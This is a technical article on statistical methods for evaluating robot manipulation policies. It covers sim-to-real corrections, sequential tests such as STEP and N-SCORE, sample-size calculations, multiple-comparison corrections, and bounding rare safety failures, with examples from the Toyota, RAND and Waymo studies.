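In one test, a diffusion policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to handle other objects. The researchers scored partial progress, with 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones. The real score on the paired objects averaged 24.6% and the simulated score 18.8%, so the correction was +5.8 points. The simulated average over all 760 objects was about 17.5%, which makes the corrected estimate about 23.3%. The average width of a 90% interval fell from 18.7 points with real trials alone to 16 with the correction. To match that with real trials alone, the lab would have needed about a third more of them, which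 corresponds to the saving of just over 25% that Badithela and colleagues report. (Each real score here averages five trials, so 60 objects meant 300 physical trials.)

The saving depends on how well simulation predicts individual results. With plenty of simulated trials, the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the differences between real and simulated scores, *Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ, so the correction can help only if those differences vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores have equal spread, the correlation between them must be above 0.5.

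| Test | Correlation in pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The variances alone would suggest savings of about 48% and 35% in the first two tests. The actual savings were smaller, probably in large part because Badithela and colleagues use intervals whose guarantee holds even for small samples. In the third test, π0 averaged 98% on the real robot, so its results varied little, and the simulator did not predict that variation. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method to certify a nearly reliable policy.

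Getting simulated results to correlate highly with real ones takes work. A policy with built-in randomness can succeed in simulation and fail on the robot from the same start, so the researchers averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a small square around each real one. They also had to make 3D models of about 120 real objects. The extra simulated objects came from an existing online collection, which makes the assumption that all setups come from one population questionable. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 82% success in simulation on the copies of real objects and 77% on the extra objects. If the extra objects were harder, the corrected estimate would be too low for the real ones.

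Other work relaxes some of these requirements. *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network on a few real results so that it can use simulated or older data with no matching real trials. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with confidence sequences, which could let a lab stop testing early. Its demonstrations use synthetic data.

### Video models as evaluators

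A learned video model can replace the hand-built simulator. It takes a camera image and a sequence of robot actions and generates a video of what would happen next. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, trained such a model, HF-WM, partly on altered actions so that it would also depict failures. They tested it on six policies from *RoboArena*, using the same 90 sessions for each. GPT-5 judged from the generated videos whether each attempt had succeeded.

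The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the predictions missed by 2.4 points on average. That agreement is impressive, but the correlation is based on only six policies, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.998. The correlation also compares totals, so errors on individual sessions can cancel out. A model that counts five failed sessions as successes and five successful ones as failures gets the total exactly right. The published examples include sessions where the model and the real outcome disagree.

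A larger reservation is that the policy's action sequences, which HF-WM received along with the first image of each session, appear to come from the real runs. If so, the robot had already done the trial, and its actions partly reflected the outcome, such as a second reach after a missed grasp. To replace a physical trial, the policy would have to choose its actions based on the generated images, and small errors could build up. The result is good evidence that the model can reconstruct what happened, but weaker evidence that it can predict the success rate of an untested policy.

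Badithela and colleagues suggest trying video models in their correction method. A video model's errors would then matter less, because real trials would measure them. The model's usefulness would depend on how closely its prediction matches the real result within each pair, which a correlation between policy averages does not show.

### Choosing which trials to run

A lab testing ten policies on 50 tasks has 500 combinations, and running each one 100 times would take 50,000 trials. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by using similarities between tasks. A policy that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange, so also testing it on the orange adds less information.

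They begin by running every policy three times on one random task. A small neural network then learns to predict the results for every combination of policy and task. It represents each task by its written description, with extra weight on the verb, because otherwise "open the door" could look too similar to "close the door". The researchers sample ten versions of the network's predictions and measure how much they disagree. High disagreement marks a combination where a trial would be informative. The score for each candidate is

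information gain / (1 + λ · cost of switching tasks)

where λ sets how much the lab minds rearranging the scene. The lab runs the highest-scoring combination three times, retrains the network and repeats. One time in ten it picks a combination at random instead.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on existing evaluation data and found that it reduced the effort needed to estimate performance across many tasks. It seems best suited to finding promising checkpoints or weak spots. The estimate for a combination with no trials is a prediction based on task similarity, and a Wilson interval doesn't apply to it. The plain average of the trials is also misleading, because the lab chose combinations whose results were hard to predict. To publish a success rate for one combination, a lab still has to run a fixed number of trials on it.

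## Testing whether one policy is better

In the pancake trials by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and policy B in 11 of 17. Despite A's lead of almost 19 percentage points, they calculated an 11% probability that B is the better policy.

The calculation uses the Bayesian distributions from the previous section. With a uniform prior for each policy,

*p*_A ~ Beta(16, 4) and *p*_B ~ Beta(12, 7)

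A computer draws a pair of values from these distributions many times and counts how often *p*_B is the higher of the two. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also plotted the distributions for smaller and larger tests with about the same success rates. The same formula gives these probabilities:

| Policy A | Policy B | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 6 of 9 | 28% |
| 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 11% |
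| 150 of 180 | 110 of 170 | under 0.01% |

A reader who sees only "83% against 65%" can't tell which row applies. According to Abuelsamen, only 70 of the 113 papers in the survey of multi-fingered hands state the number of trials behind a success rate.

Whether 11% is low enough depends on the decision. A developer choosing which policy to keep working on should pick A, but publishing the claim that A is better requires stronger evidence, especially since the 11% depends on the prior. Two versions of a policy often perform almost equally well, and a prior that reflects this would move the probability closer to 50%.

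The more common approach is a hypothesis test, which needs no prior. It limits how often a lab would declare a winner between two equally good policies (a false positive), usually to 5%. For the pancake policies, a rough 95% interval for A's lead runs from −10 to +47 points, so a lab using an ordinary test would not declare a winner. With ten times the trials and the same success rates, the interval would run from 10 to 28 points.

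### Independent trials and matched pairs

Suppose each policy runs from its own randomly drawn starts. If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, the number of trials needed per policy is about

*n* ≈ [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false positive rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes 356 trials per policy, and distinguishing 60% from 80% takes 82. With 15 trials per policy, the median in Abuelsamen's survey, the gap has to be almost 50 points to be detected with the same power.

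Matched starts can reduce these numbers. Suppose two versions of the mug policy each run once from the same 57 starts:

| | Old version succeeds | Old version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New version succeeds** | 31 | 14 |
| **New version fails** | 3 | 9 |

The new version succeeds in 45 of 57 trials (79%) and the old one in 34 (60%). In 40 pairs the two versions had the same result, which doesn't help show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 17. The new version won 14 of these and the old one won 3. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these pairs, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 1.3%. The new version's lead is therefore significant at the 5% level.

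Detecting a 20-point gap between policies that disagree in 30% of pairs takes 57 pairs, compared with 82 independent trials per policy. The figure for pairs comes from the sample-size formula given earlier with *PhAIL*'s test of success rates.

Pairing reduces the number of trials this much only if the policies disagree in about 30% of pairs. If their results from the same start were independent, policies with success rates of 60% and 80% would disagree in 44% of pairs, and the lab would need 84 pairs. Pairing therefore helps when some starts are hard for both policies and others are easy for both. In Cowling's ball trials, repeated runs from the same placement were almost independent, so pairing would probably not have reduced the number of trials much. The lab should still match the starts to keep the comparison fair, but it should estimate the disagreement rate from a few practice pairs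 before planning a smaller test.

### Overlapping intervals and inconclusive results

The difference between the two mug versions is significant, even though their 95% Wilson intervals, 67–88% and 47–71%, overlap. Overlapping intervals therefore don't mean that a test found no difference.

Two policies' success rates can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. One reason is that the intervals ignore the pairing between trials, but this can happen with independent trials too. If each rate has a standard error *s*, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96*s*, or 3.92*s*. The standard error of the difference is √2 × *s*, so the gap is already significant at 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or 2.77*s*. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros and colleagues warn against judging significance by overlap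 and report hypothesis tests alongside the uncertainty of each rate.

Finding no significant difference between two policies doesn't show that they are equal. Snyder and colleagues compared two open vision-language-action policies, Octo and OpenVLA, at putting a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76, but none of the tests they tried found a significant difference. A rough 95% interval for OpenVLA's lead runs from −4 to +20 percentage points, so OpenVLA could be slightly worse or much better. Octo's success rate fell from 68% to 59% when distracting objects were added more often, but that comparison was also inconclusive.

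They then calculated that, if the measured rates were the true ones, even an idealised test given both rates in advance would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the differences with 200 trials per policy. An 80% chance would have required about 500 trials per policy.

To claim that two policies are equally good, a lab has to choose in advance how large a difference it would ignore, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. If both policies succeed about 70% of the time and the margin is five percentage points, the lab would need at least 645 trials per policy to show this with a 95% interval, even if the measured difference were zero.

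### Stopping while ahead

Suppose the old and new mug policies both have a true success rate of 50%. The new one has a 41% chance of being ahead after ten pairs of trials. But it has a 66% chance of being ahead at some point during those ten pairs, so a developer who stops testing once it is ahead can usually report a lead.

Running trials until the result is statistically significant makes a false positive more likely. A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false positive if the lab uses it once per experiment. If the lab instead checks the same growing experiment ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 19%. A lab that tests after 50 pairs and, if the result isn't significant, adds 50 more and tests again has about an 8% chance. The developer may not intend to mislead, since running more trials after an unclear result seems careful.

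The lab can fix the number of trials and test once at the end. But it has to choose that number without knowing how much the policies' success rates differ, so it may run far more trials than it needs to detect a large difference, or too few to detect a small one. Sequential tests account for repeated checks in advance, so the lab can check the results after every pair of trials and stop early.

### A sequential test for success and failure

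The sequential test that Snyder and colleagues designed for small robot experiments is called STEP. It works as follows:

1. The lab chooses a false positive limit, such as 5%, and the maximum number of trials per policy, such as 50.
2. A program spreads the 5% evenly over the 50 possible stopping points. After the first pair, the total chance of a false positive may be at most 0.1%, after the second 0.2%, and so on.
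3. For each stopping point, the program lists every possible combination of successes for the two policies. It calculates how likely each combination would be if the policies had the same true rate, using about 100 different values for that rate.
4. It then marks as many combinations as possible as grounds for stopping, while keeping the total chance of a false positive within the limit for every one of those rates.
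5. The evaluator runs a pair of trials, looks up the two totals, and either declares a winner or runs another pair.

All the heavy calculation happens before the robot moves. Suppose the new policy succeeds in the first three trials and the old one fails in all three. If the policies were equally good, the probability of this result could be as high as 1.6%. That is far above the 0.3% the test allows by that point, so the evaluator will usually have to continue. After six pairs of trials with this outcome, the probability is at most 0.02%, and the test can stop.

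If the new policy is no better than the old one, a lab using STEP has at most a 5% chance of declaring it better at any point within the maximum number of trials. This guarantee assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the same distribution of starts, and that the lab does not change the 5% limit or the maximum number of trials after seeing results. STEP uses only the two running totals, so matched starts do not increase its power.

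Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to results from real robots. In one comparison, two checkpoints of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. Using STEP, the researchers could have concluded that the second was better after 19 trials per checkpoint. With a planned maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, they would have needed 23, so a much higher maximum adds few trials when the gap is large. In another comparison, one policy cleaned up a spill in 80% of trials with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP needed only 8 trials with each kind of object.

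Older sequential tests did about as well as STEP in both cases, but STEP needed fewer trials in harder ones. On a simulated block-stacking task, one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. STEP detected the difference after 225 trials per policy, while two older methods took 329 and 417. Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, 32% fewer than the slower of those two methods.

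Stopping a test early tends to exaggerate the gap between the policies, because a test is most likely to stop when the leading policy has been lucky. A lab that wants to report how much better a policy is, as well as that it is better, should continue to a fixed number of trials.

### Betting on the new policy

*Beyond Binary Success*, published in March 2026, extends sequential testing to progress scores. Its test, N-SCORE, works like a series of bets that the new policy will score higher than the old one. The evidence starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the evaluator updates it:

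new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ(*r*_new − *r*_old)]

Here *r*_new and *r*_old are the two progress scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, also between 0 and 1. With ξ fixed at 0.5, four pairs might go like this:

| Pair | New policy | Old policy | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
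| 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.17 |

To keep the false positive rate at or below 5%, the evaluator stops and declares the new policy better once the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20. If the new policy beat the old one by 0.6 in every pair, as it did in the first, the evidence would reach 20 after 12 pairs.

The limit holds because these bets make no profit on average when the new policy is no better. The average of *r*_new − *r*_old is then zero or negative, so each multiplier averages at most 1, and so does the evidence. If the evidence reached 20 in more than 5% of such experiments, and those experiments stopped there, the average evidence would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

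The guarantee limits how often the test declares the new policy better when it is not. It does not mean that a policy declared better has a 95% chance of being better, although one theorem in the paper words it that way. That chance also depends on what share of the lab's new policies are real improvements. If only one in ten is, and the test detects 80% of real improvements and has a 5% false positive rate, then 36% of the policies it declares better are no better than the old policy.

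The size of the bet, ξ, affects how quickly the evidence grows. With ξ = 1, a single pair in which the new policy scores 0 and the old policy scores 1 would permanently reduce the evidence to zero. With a tiny ξ, even a large advantage would take a long time to show. N-SCORE must set ξ before seeing the next pair, so it estimates the distributions of both policies' scores from the earlier pairs and chooses the ξ that should make the evidence grow fastest.

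N-SCORE requires scores with a known minimum and maximum, and it assumes independent trials. Unlike STEP, it doesn't need a maximum number of trials set in advance, so a lab can keep adding trials. Starting both policies from matched conditions also helps, because a pair of trials with equal scores leaves the evidence unchanged.

*Beyond Binary Success* compares the two methods on the five long real-robot tasks from the Toyota Research Institute's study. Two policies had each run 50 times per task, and the table shows how many trials per policy each test would have used before stopping.

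| Task | STEP, success only | N-SCORE, progress |
|---|---|---|
| Set a breakfast tray | 15 | 12 |
| Clear a kitchen counter | 23 | 16 |
| Core and slice an apple | no decision | 29 |
| Clean a litter box | no decision | 36 |
| Install a bicycle brake rotor | no decision | no decision |
| **Total trials, both policies** | **376 of 500** | **286 of 500** |

Using progress scores reduced the number of physical trials by 43% compared with running all 500, and by 24% compared with STEP. The 70% reduction in the paper's abstract comes from simulated tasks. An older betting method called WSR needed only 260 physical trials, so the reduction here comes from progress scores and early stopping rather than from N-SCORE itself. These stopping points come from a single recorded order of trials, and another order would change them.

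On the apple and litter-box tasks, the progress test detected a difference between the policies that the success test did not. This supports the claim that one policy gets further through the task on average, but not that it finishes more often. When trials are scored only as success or failure, STEP needs fewer trials than N-SCORE, with an average of 95 per policy compared with about 118 over 35 simulated pairs of success rates.

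### Several policies and several tasks

Testing many policies creates the same problem as checking one experiment many times. Suppose a lab tests ten variants of the mug policy ten times each, and all ten have a true success rate of 50%. The chance that one or more variants succeed at least eight times is 43%. A paper that reported only that best variant would describe an improvement that doesn't exist.

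The Bonferroni correction divides the false positive limit by the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair among *k* policies takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 tests, so three policies need three tests, each at 1.67% instead of 5%. Ten policies need 45 tests, each at 0.11%, which takes far more trials. A lab can run fewer trials by picking a promising variant informally and then comparing it once with the old policy in new trials. That comparison should exclude the trials used to choose the variant.

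The right correction for multiple tests depends on the claim. For the three simulated tasks mentioned above, Snyder and colleagues ran each test at the 1% significance level and reported a combined limit of 3% for the claim that one policy was better on all three. This correction is stricter than necessary because the claim requires all three tests to succeed. If the claim is false for even one task, the chance of declaring it true is at most 1%. A claim that a policy is better on at least one of three tasks does need the correction, because one false positive would be enough to support it.

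### The Toyota study

The fullest example of these methods on real robots is the July 2025 study by Barreiros and colleagues, which tested whether training a policy on many tasks first helps it learn a particular one. They used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations to train the many-task policy from the earlier time-limit comparison, which they call a large behaviour model. They then compared single-task policies with this model and with versions of it that had been trained further.

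The comparison covered eight real tasks. Three were short tasks that the large model had seen in training. The other five were long and new to it, and on those the researchers compared only the further-trained and single-task policies. Each policy ran 50 times per task and condition in the blind bundles described earlier, for a total of 1,800 physical trials. The researchers also ran more than 47,000 simulated trials.

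They compared success rates with a sequential test that Tze Leung Lai published in 1988. They compared average progress scores with Welch's *t*-test, which does not assume equal spread. This test is only approximate for progress scores, but they considered 50 trials enough for the approximation to work. They applied the Bonferroni correction to the comparisons among policies within each task, but not across tasks, because that would have made the individual tests too strict. They also tested the combined results from all the tasks.

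Fifty trials per policy is a lot for this field, but when success rates are near 50%, it gives 80% power only for gaps of at least about 28 percentage points, or 32 after correcting for three comparisons. The study could therefore miss moderate improvements on individual tasks. The table shows how often the further-trained model was significantly better than the single-task policy.

| Setting | Measure | Significantly better |
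|---|---|---|
| Real robot, familiar tasks | Success | 2 of 3 |
| Real robot, familiar tasks, changed station or objects | Success | 2 of 5 |
| Simulation, familiar tasks | Success | 3 of 16 |
| Simulation, familiar tasks, changed appearance | Success | 10 of 16 |
| Real robot, new long tasks | Success | 2 of 5 |
| Real robot, new long tasks | Progress | 4 of 5 |

The two success rates for turning the mug were only four points apart, so this must be the one familiar real task without a significant difference under normal conditions. When the researchers combined tasks, the further-trained model was significantly better in every setting. On the breakfast task, it made more progress after training on 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them.

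The results also suggest that training on many tasks makes a policy more robust. The gap in the combined simulation results widened when the appearance of the scene changed. The number of significant results in simulation also rose from 3 to 10, but this is weak evidence on its own, because that number depends on the power of each test as well as the size of the gaps.

Without further training, the large model did no better than the single-task policy in any of the eight real-world comparisons and did significantly worse in three.

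The further-trained model also did significantly worse than the single-task policy on one simulated task in each condition. It turned a cup upside down in 33.5% of trials, compared with 68.5% for the single-task policy. This was a real fault, since the robot never left its starting position in 89 of the model's 200 trials. The other poor result, on stacking plates with a changed appearance, had no clear explanation. With 16 tasks and no correction for multiple comparisons, a false positive would not be surprising.

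After the trials, Barreiros and colleagues found an error in the large model's training. The training software rescales robot measurements, such as hand positions, to a common range, using limits calculated separately for each source of data. Because of a bug, it had rescaled some data with another source's limits. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so they retrained the large model and tested it on the 16 familiar simulated tasks. The correction made little difference under normal conditions. When the appearance of the simulated scenes was changed, the corrected model did better on four tasks and overall.

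The bug therefore probably hurt the large model, which adds credibility to the finding that many-task training helps. The poor results of the large model without further training are less certain, because nobody has repeated those real trials with the corrected version. No statistical test could have revealed the bug, because a significant result is evidence that two programs perform differently in the tested conditions, and that difference could come from the training method or from a mistake in the code. Snyder and colleagues had a similar problem in an earlier round of carrot trials, when their software failed to pass the policies' rotation commands to the robot properly. They still published the comparison, but called the policies "Policy A" and "Policy B" instead of Octo and OpenVLA.

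The tests also treat each trained policy as fixed, so they do not account for random variation between training runs. This is less of a problem for the Toyota study than for a study of one task, because the researchers trained separate single-task and fine-tuned policies for each task. But all the fine-tuned policies started from the same large model, so the study cannot show how much the results would change if that model were trained again.

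### Whether labs can afford it

Many labs say they can't run hundreds of trials. The robot time needed depends heavily on the gap between the policies' success rates and on the time per trial. The *RoboDojo* benchmark took about 1.1 minutes per trial, while Barreiros and colleagues report that slicing an apple could take the robot up to three minutes, not counting the time to set up the next trial. The table therefore gives the robot time at 1.1 and at 5 minutes per trial.

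| Comparison | Trials, both policies | At 1.1 min | At 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% against 92%, STEP (towel folding) | 38 | 0.7 hours | 3 hours |
| 60% against 80%, matched pairs, 30% disagreement | 114 | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| 60% against 80%, independent trials | 164 | 3 hours | 14 hours |
| 60% against 70%, independent trials | 712 | 13 hours | 59 hours |

A lab can confirm a large improvement in an afternoon, so it is hard to argue that testing takes too long for a paper's main claim. That argument is much stronger for ten-point gaps, particularly on tasks that use up food or need a long reset. At five minutes per trial, the 1,800 trials in the Toyota study would take 150 hours, and few university labs could spare that much robot time for one paper.

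A lab that can't run enough trials can still publish its counts and the interval for the difference, and call the comparison inconclusive. It can also reduce the number of trials needed by choosing tasks on which the policies should differ more, or by using progress scores. If it skips the test, another group may spend months building on an improvement that was only chance. Barreiros and colleagues consider this a serious risk. Many of the effects they measured were detectable only with more trials than usual, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

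## Finding rare and serious failures

Fifty trials per policy can be enough to tell which of two policies for handling mugs succeeds more often, but not how often either one does harm. A policy that breaks a glass once in 500 attempts has about a 90% chance of completing 50 trials without breaking any. Even if it broke one, its success rate might not change.

### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose each trial fails independently with probability *f*. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is then (1 − *f*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, a clean run rules out every failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value of *f* at which

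(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is above 30 or so.

For 20 successes in 20 trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the limit to 16.8%, so the true success rate could be as low as 83.2%. The one-sided limit usually suits safety questions better, because only a high failure rate is a concern.

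Solving for *n* gives the number of clean trials that would rule out a given failure rate:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995. The table shows what these limits would mean for a robot that performs 1,000 operations a day.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Expected failures at that rate |
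|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 a day |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 a day |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 a day |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

At the pace of the *RoboDojo* benchmark, 299 trials take less than six hours and 2,995 take about 56 hours. One failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. Even a policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

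*Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method broke no pegs in 500 simulated insertions, which puts an upper limit of 0.6% on the breakage rate. The trials came from five training runs with 100 trials each, so this limit applies to the average of the five policies. The limit for any one policy is 3%.

### The RAND calculation

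In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

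Measuring the death rate takes far longer than putting an upper limit on it. With *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not show that the cars were safe enough in terms of deaths before they went on sale. A few million miles could be enough to show this for injuries or crashes, but only if none occurred.

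Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has since driven almost that far, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

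This is consistent with RAND's calculation. Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could prove before release, while Waymo collected these miles by carrying passengers. Waymo's significant result also concerns a more common outcome than death, and it applies only to the kind of driving its cars did. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo notes that its cities have little snow. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would reduce statistical power. A robotics lab that does the same must assume that its latest policy is no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

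Designed tests can reveal an unsafe system much sooner. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. They estimated one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, and found previously unknown dangerous situations. Finding faults in such a poor system doesn't take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but certifying a good system remains hard.

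*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND and others had relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the binomial formula above. The larger figure is based on 96 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to work well.

*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the Poisson version of the formula for exposure measured in miles or hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none during an exposure *R* is e^(−λ*R*), so the necessary exposure is about 3/λ. A lab therefore needs about 300 hours without a hard failure to show that a robot has fewer than one per 100 hours.

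### Equal success rates, unequal harm

These calculations also depend on what counts as a failure, since a dropped towel, a broken glass and a struck person can each be one failed trial, and successful trials can include collisions. Suppose two mug policies each perform 1,000 operations, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on the rack, nothing hit | 940 | 890 |
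| Mug on the rack, another object knocked over | 10 | 60 |
| Mug left on the table | 47 | 20 |
| Mug broken | 3 | 28 |
| Person struck | 0 | 2 |
| **Success rate** | **95%** | **95%** |

Policy B leaves 27 fewer mugs on the table but causes more damage and hits a person twice, so it would suit only an owner who minded the leftover mugs more. Yet there is a 54% chance that policy B will break no mugs and hit no one in a 20-trial test.

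Policy A struck no one in a thousand operations, which is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, or three people a day. The table is strong evidence that A breaks fewer mugs, but it doesn't establish that A is less likely to hit someone.

Warehouse operators already distinguish failures by severity. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) treats a failed pick as minor if the item stays undamaged in its container, because the robot can try again. An item on the floor may block other robots or need a person to remove it, and picking up two items at once causes errors later in the process. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025), which compared picking methods over 2 million physical picks, also notes that failures requiring human help are more serious.

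*Stow* (2025) gives a measured damage rate for an Amazon system that packs items into fabric shelves. In 100,000 warehouse attempts, 244 caused damage, or 0.24%. At 1,000 operations a day, that is between two and three damaged items. A 20-trial test of the same system would have found no damage about 95% of the time. (The system combines learned vision with engineered motion planning, so the figure doesn't carry over to policies that learn the whole task.)

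### Scoring safety apart from success

On a real robot arm, *OopsieVerse* (2026) found a contrast like the one between policies A and B. Two policies each made ten attempts at putting a cereal box on a shelf near fragile objects and ten at pouring water near a laptop. One policy learned from demonstrations by people who saw no information about damage. The other learned from a larger set, after the researchers removed every demonstration in which an object suffered more than slight damage.

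| Training demonstrations | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage information | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Damaging ones removed | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The success rates differ by one trial. If the two policies were equally safe, a gap in unsafe behaviour at least this large would occur about 0.03% of the time. Even a small test can therefore reveal a difference in safety when harm is common. Harm was common here because the tasks put vulnerable objects within reach.

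*SafeStage* (2026) divides the success rate into safe and unsafe successes, and separately reports violations as a share of all trials. The violation rate can mislead without the success rate, because a policy can keep violations low by hardly moving or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task.

A safety measure that counts only successful trials can miss harm done in failed ones. *RATE* (2026) reports the share of successful trials in which contact stayed within a safe limit, for three real tasks with 20 trials each. A policy that succeeded within the limit five times and crushed the object in the other 15 trials would score 100% on this measure. Readers could tell from its 25% success rate that it often failed, but not that it crushed anything.

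Other labs include safety in their definition of success. In *ForceLDM* (2026), a trial succeeds only if the robot finishes within two minutes and keeps the contact force below 25 newtons. But the success rate alone doesn't show how many failed trials were too forceful and how many were slow or incomplete. Publishing the peak force of each trial would let readers identify the forceful ones.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety scores to two simulated benchmarks without changing their success rules. On one benchmark, fifteen policies with average success rates above 90% broke at least one safety limit in 18–28% of trials. Some limits are strict, such as a ban on moving an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 mm, so many of these trials may have been harmless.

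Their severity index helps with this problem. For each limit a trial exceeds, the index divides the excess by a fixed scale and caps the result at 1. The trial's score is the highest of these results. For contact force, the limit and the scale are both 200 newtons, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1. OpenVLA had the fewest unsafe successes of 18 policies, partly because many of its unsafe trials were failures, but it had the third-worst average severity.

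In a small pilot by Fan and colleagues on a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful trials were unsafe. The 95% interval for this rate is wide, from 6% to 34%, but the pilot shows that unsafe successes also occur outside simulation.

### What to record

Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, argues that completing tasks is not enough to show that a robot is ready for deployment, and lists force, damage and interventions among the things to record. For the mug robot, a log might contain:

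| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hard failure | Mug broken or out of reach, safety stop |
| Intervention | Person stops, corrects or frees the arm, with the reason |
| Near miss | Arm touches a glass without tipping it over |
| Severity | Nuisance, help needed, damage, injury |
| Exposure | Hours of operation and number of mugs attempted |

Arkhangelskiy's *PhAIL* trials show how much one of these entries can vary between policies.

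| Policy | Trials ended by a safety stop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 2.0% of 151 | 0.7–5.7% |
| π0.5 | 4.2% of 165 | 2.1–8.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4.2% of 165 | 2.1–8.5% |
| SmolVLA | 18.6% of 118 | 12.6–26.6% |

At these rates, 1,000 trials would include about 20 safety stops for ACT and 186 for SmolVLA. SmolVLA clearly stopped more often than the others, but the data don't show a clear difference between ACT and either π0.5 or GR00T. Arkhangelskiy calls the rates lower bounds on interventions because they exclude cases where objects fell outside the workspace. ACT's hard failures included more of these cases, while SmolVLA's included more safety stops. A combined hard-failure rate would hide this difference, which matters to people near the robot.

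Intervention counts also depend on the people who step in. *Habilis-β* (2026) partly standardizes these counts in continuous runs that typically last an hour. The evaluator records an intervention each time the robot exceeds the task's time limit or the operator stops it. Gao and colleagues point out that a lower count is not always safer, because withholding necessary help can cause harm. The log should therefore show what happened after a person stepped in and when nobody did.

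Excluding trials can remove evidence needed to assess safety. *AutoEval* (2025) ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions. It automatically repeated trials in which the robot's motors failed after harsh contact, and reported only trials without these failures. That may be reasonable for estimating task success, but a safety log must include the harsh contacts.

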